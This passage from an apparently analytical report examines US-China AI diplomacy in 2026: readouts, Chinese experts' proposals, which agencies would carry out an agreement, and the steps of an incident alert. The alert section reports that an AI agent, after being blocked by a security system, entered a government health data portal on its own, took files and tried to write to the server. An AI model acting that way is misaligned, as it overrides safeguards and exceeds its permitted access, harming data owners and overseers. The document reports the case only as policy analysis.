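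Xinhua's Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting contains neither the minimum guardrails nor the military pledge. This does not prove that Bessent was wrong, since readouts are short and selective. But a Chinese general who read only his own government's account would not know that Xi had promised anything new. The two governments' accounts had already differed in May and September:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
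|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | No formal White House announcement; Bessent spoke of keeping models from non-state actors | The two countries will start a government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November" | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails", and humans in military decisions | More communication to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control |

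ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' September texts, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still called it "artificial intelligence". In the Shenzhen readout, Xinhua used "superintelligence" for what Trump wanted to cooperate on and "artificial intelligence" for what Xi wanted to control.

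The new term could cause confusion. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed a statement against developing superintelligence, by which they meant AI far beyond human ability. Trump uses the word for all AI, including today's chatbots. An American official who offers to discuss "SI risks" may therefore mean something much more ordinary than a Chinese scientist would expect.

### The November round

The two governments had scheduled the next round of their dialogue for November, but it does not appear to have taken place as a separate meeting. On 8 October a reporter asked Mao Ning when it would happen and whether senior officials would attend, and Mao suggested asking the responsible department (Wallstreetcn, 2026). On 24 November, in an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) still wrote that the round was set for that month. Neither government seems to have published a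 date, a list of participants or a result.

Washington may count the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue, and the American text required only an exchange "by" November. That would be a generous interpretation, because the presidents met for about an hour and also discussed trade, Taiwan, drugs and Iran, which left little time for AI risks. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

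On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would bring the talks much closer to the work of Zhou Bowen's laboratory and America's CAISI, but as of early December it was still an expectation.

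### What Chinese experts want from the talks

Several Chinese foreign policy scholars published proposals around the time of Trump's visit in May. Concordia AI collected them in its newsletter and noted that they were not official policy. Most are more modest than the joint statements Chinese scientists have signed with foreign colleagues.

In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in Davos for the official dialogue to resume. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI. Both were asking for talks to take place, while the scholars who wrote in May had to say what the talks should cover.

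Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua, called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic. She proposed small steps where both countries face the same danger:

- technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety
- joint or parallel exercises in which officials rehearse an AI emergency
- discussion of terms and risk frameworks
- ways to communicate about AI incidents

Xiao's best argument for the last item is that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. A warning would then benefit both sides even if they trusted each other little. Exercises could be the most useful short-term step, because officials would learn what they needed to know in an emergency before they faced a real one.

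Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao wants to extend the Lima statement to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and bring it into the United Nations. He also wants China and the United States to turn its general principle into detailed methods for assessing and controlling risk. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, so he proposes agreed red lines for its use. Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia held a joint meeting in Shenzhen, which would have been a natural place to extend the nuclear understanding to Russia, but the pledge Bessent described was only between the United States and China.

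Cai Cuihong, of an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, set three conditions for cooperation:

1. It must be reciprocal. The countries would exchange information on incidents, tests and methods for detecting deepfakes, but China would not accept rules or reviews that Washington had designed alone.
2. It must have a limited scope, such as cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control, critical infrastructure and nuclear command. Officials should not use AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.
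3. It must be open to developing countries and not become a club for a few powers.

Cai's third condition is hard to reconcile with the first two, because two governments can exchange sensitive information about incidents more easily than a hundred can. A sensible compromise would be to keep individual alerts private and share general lessons more widely. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and influential think tank, leans more towards a two-country approach than Cai does. In an essay published on the day Trump arrived, it argued that only China and the United States can push the world towards effective governance of AI.

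The governments have since adopted some of these ideas, at least on paper. The September incident channel resembles a proposal that both Xiao and Cai had made, and Bessent's exchange of testing practices resembles another. The overlap suggests that the Chinese experts correctly judged what both governments would accept. It does not show that they persuaded anyone, since American companies wanted something similar. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, spoke of a "red telephone" between the two countries.

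### The American calls for a slower pace

None of the proposals from May includes a slowdown by either country. Calls for one have come mainly from Americans. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

The foreign ministry was responding to Dario Amodei's essay when it alleged "fearmongering" in September, so its remark should not be taken as China's answer to the employees' letter. Gao Wen's insistence on development is more relevant, though he is only one government adviser. He makes an exception for systems that could rewrite their own goals, which overlaps with the letter's concern about AI that speeds up its own development.

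The letter should in principle be easier for Beijing to accept than a call for China to stop. Tools that let each country check the other's pace could satisfy Cai's demand for reciprocity. But Chinese officials would probably ask why a country several months behind should agree to keep the same pace as the leader, since that would preserve the American lead. Any agreement on pace would have to address this objection, and the negotiations would almost certainly include chips.

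### Does shared concern lead to cooperation?

The clearest reason for optimism is that the two sides now talk about AI in similar terms. Bessent wants to keep "human judgment firmly in command" of AI, and Xi wants AI always under human control. TC260's framework lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse among its risks, as American official documents do. The think tank essay from May relies on the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research by scientists from many countries. Officials in Geneva in 2024 had much less shared material to work with.

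China also has experts whom American experts could talk to. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have signed red-line statements with Western scientists, and Zhou's laboratory has published thresholds that testers elsewhere could examine. They also have a route into diplomacy, because the foreign ministry relies heavily on outside experts, especially those at the Tsinghua institute led by Xue Lan, where Fu Ying is honorary dean. The Asia Society suggests watching whether Zeng Yi joins the Chinese delegation, as a sign of Beijing's approach. It found that American officials had not yet engaged seriously with these experts, even at international meetings they both attended.

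But advisers cannot commit their government, and the ministries that lead the talks have other priorities. Bessent, for the United States, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, for China, are in charge of both AI and trade. This gives the talks better access to top leaders than the Geneva session had, but it also ties them to tariffs and farm exports. The current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). An AI dialogue that began within the trade talks could easily stop if those talks break down.

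Neither government wants criminals or terrorists to have a model that can break into a power grid, but they disagree about what to do. Bessent says he wants to halt the spread of powerful models to such groups. Taken literally, that would mean fewer open-weight releases, whereas China's October export draft and Cai's second condition both favour openness. After Shenzhen, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said America's technological lead was the best defence against them.

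Biological weapons may be a better subject for early work. The Asia Society thinks nuclear, biological and chemical risks could offer the most practical agenda for technical exchange, since neither country wants knowledge of how to make such weapons to spread. Cyber skills are harder to discuss because each government uses them against the other. An American tester who explained how to measure a model's hacking ability might reveal which attacks American agencies care about. The open-weight problem would remain with biology, but the two sides could at least compare ways of removing dangerous knowledge from a model before its release.

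Beijing's views on global rules are another obstacle. On 28 September the foreign ministry said it wanted to continue the dialogue but stressed the central role of the United Nations, Xinhua's Japanese service reported. The Express Tribune's headline, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), mentions only the dialogue. On 16 November, after the United States and nine other countries had signed an agreement on AI supply chains, Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" groups, according to China News Service (2026). The same day, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

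Trump and Xi discussed AI three days after the new chip restrictions, so the two governments can evidently compete over hardware and still talk about risk. But the restrictions make some kinds of cooperation less likely. Chinese laboratories already short of chips will find it hard to believe that Washington wants them to do more testing while it reduces their supply.

Trump's views also limit the talks. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting he said, "I oppose strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI." This position seems to rule out the kind of global body the Shanghai Consensus called for, at least while he is president. Incident alerts and exchanges between testers are still possible, since he has agreed to the alerts and his treasury secretary has proposed the exchanges.

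Chinese concern about AI therefore seems to do more to widen the range of subjects for talks than to make agreement likely. The timing of the talks supports this. They stopped when the American government lost interest, even though Chinese concern was growing, and restarted when relations between the two presidents were warmer. New AI models probably also helped restart them, since Bessent and the Chinese think tank both cited Anthropic's Mythos when explaining why the subject had become urgent.

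### Who could carry out an agreement?

The Asia Society's analysis from mid-2026 describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries: the people who understand frontier models best lack the power to act, while the agencies with power often cannot evaluate the models. The main jobs are divided roughly as follows:

| Job | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models | CAISI, and the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and other institutions |
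| Control releases at home | No general authority; testing is voluntary | The CAC, for services offered to the public |
| Judge cyber threats | The National Security Agency and other security agencies | The public security and state security ministries |
| Speak to the other country | Treasury, with the State Department | The commerce and foreign ministries |
| Overrule the other agencies | The White House | Xi and the Party's top leaders |

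CAISI would be the natural American partner for technical talks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI let it evaluate their advanced models, but it cannot block a release. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. In June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations, though its joint assessment with Britain of Kimi K3 appeared in July. CAISI is well informed about Chinese models because it has tested them, but those tests could also make Chinese officials wary of it.

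An American executive order from June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, so that security agencies can measure the models' cyber abilities against a classified benchmark. Developers can decline. The benchmark's secrecy would limit what Americans could tell Chinese officials about the tests, which is a problem for Bessent's plan to exchange best practices.

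CnAISDA would have to rely on its members to test models. One of the most important members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on a US trade blacklist since 2025. The foreign ministry can speak about principles, but the Asia Society judges that the ministry lacks the technical skill, rank and budget to direct the bodies that manage AI. The commerce ministry can bargain with export controls, though the state planning agency can intervene in sensitive cases.

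Each country therefore has only part of what an agreement on pre-release testing would require. The CAC could order new tests in China, but the country has few experts who could work with security agencies to design them. The United States has more experienced testers, but nobody there can make a company cooperate. If Washington persuaded Beijing to commit to testing, Beijing might find it easier to enforce that commitment on its own companies than Washington would.

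Officials who never meet the Americans may matter most. The Asia Society singles out Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who sits on the Party bodies that oversee national security and the CAC. According to Xinhua's readout, he attended the Shenzhen meeting with He Lifeng and Foreign Minister Wang Yi. Someone with influence over China's AI regulator therefore heard the discussion, although he would probably have attended a summit of this kind anyway.

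The Asia Society expects the process to take at least one or two years. It predicts technical channels, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures, beginning with cyber and biological misuse. The dangers that most worry the cautious Chinese scientists, self-improving AI and loss of control, would come up only in its most optimistic scenario.

### An incident alert, step by step

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the 2026 talks, but much of it is still missing, as a real case helps to show. In June 2026 a security system blocked an OpenAI agent that was collecting Australian medical data. CCTV News reports that the agent then got into a government health data portal on its own, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September, two days after the White House announced the channel.

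Suppose the agent had entered a Chinese health ministry's system instead. For an alert to help, officials would have to get through several steps:

1. **OpenAI tells the US government.** The September agreement, as published, places no duty on companies to report incidents and sets no deadline. A government cannot pass on a warning that it has not received.
2. **American officials decide whether the incident is serious enough.** Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify. A theft of files with no lasting damage might count as a diplomatic emergency or as an ordinary data breach.
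3. **Someone sends the message.** Neither government has publicly named the office that would do so. Bessent negotiated the channel, but the Treasury does not monitor rogue software. If the agent had entered a military network, officials would also have to choose between this channel and the separate one for military crises.
4. **The message explains what happened.** Chinese engineers would want to know which model was responsible, how it got in and whether it was still running. American officials might hesitate to describe a weakness that Chinese hackers could use elsewhere. The governments have not said what information an alert must contain.
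5. **Chinese officials decide whether to believe it.** "Our AI did it by accident" is also what a government would say after a deliberate attack. The computer logs could help, but no published rule allows the other side to see them.
6. **Somebody stops the agent and repairs the damage.** OpenAI can shut down an agent that runs on its own servers. If the agent ran on a downloaded Chinese model, neither its developer nor Beijing could switch off every copy.

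The channel may not even exist yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, said in early October that he understood it was already operating. In November Bessent said only that the two countries had agreed to establish it. Both could be right if officials had exchanged contact details but not settled any procedures.

An AI hotline would be harder to set up than the comparison with the Cold War "red telephone" suggests. The link between Moscow and Washington, actually an encrypted telegraph line, began operating in August 1963, about two months after the two governments signed the agreement. It needed no list of qualifying incidents because the leaders could decide for themselves when to use it. An AI incident may begin with an engineer at a private company who notices strange behaviour and does not know whether it matters. That engineer's alert has to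 reach the other country's government quickly enough to prevent a mistake.

American and Chinese officials could settle most of the first four steps without revealing secrets. They could name a contact office in each country, agree on a few examples of serious incidents and write a short standard form. Xiao's proposed exercises would then test whether the system worked. The fifth step is harder because it depends on trust, and the sixth depends on choices developers make before anything goes wrong. Abiri similarly argues in his Caixin article that an alert comes only after the event, so the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.
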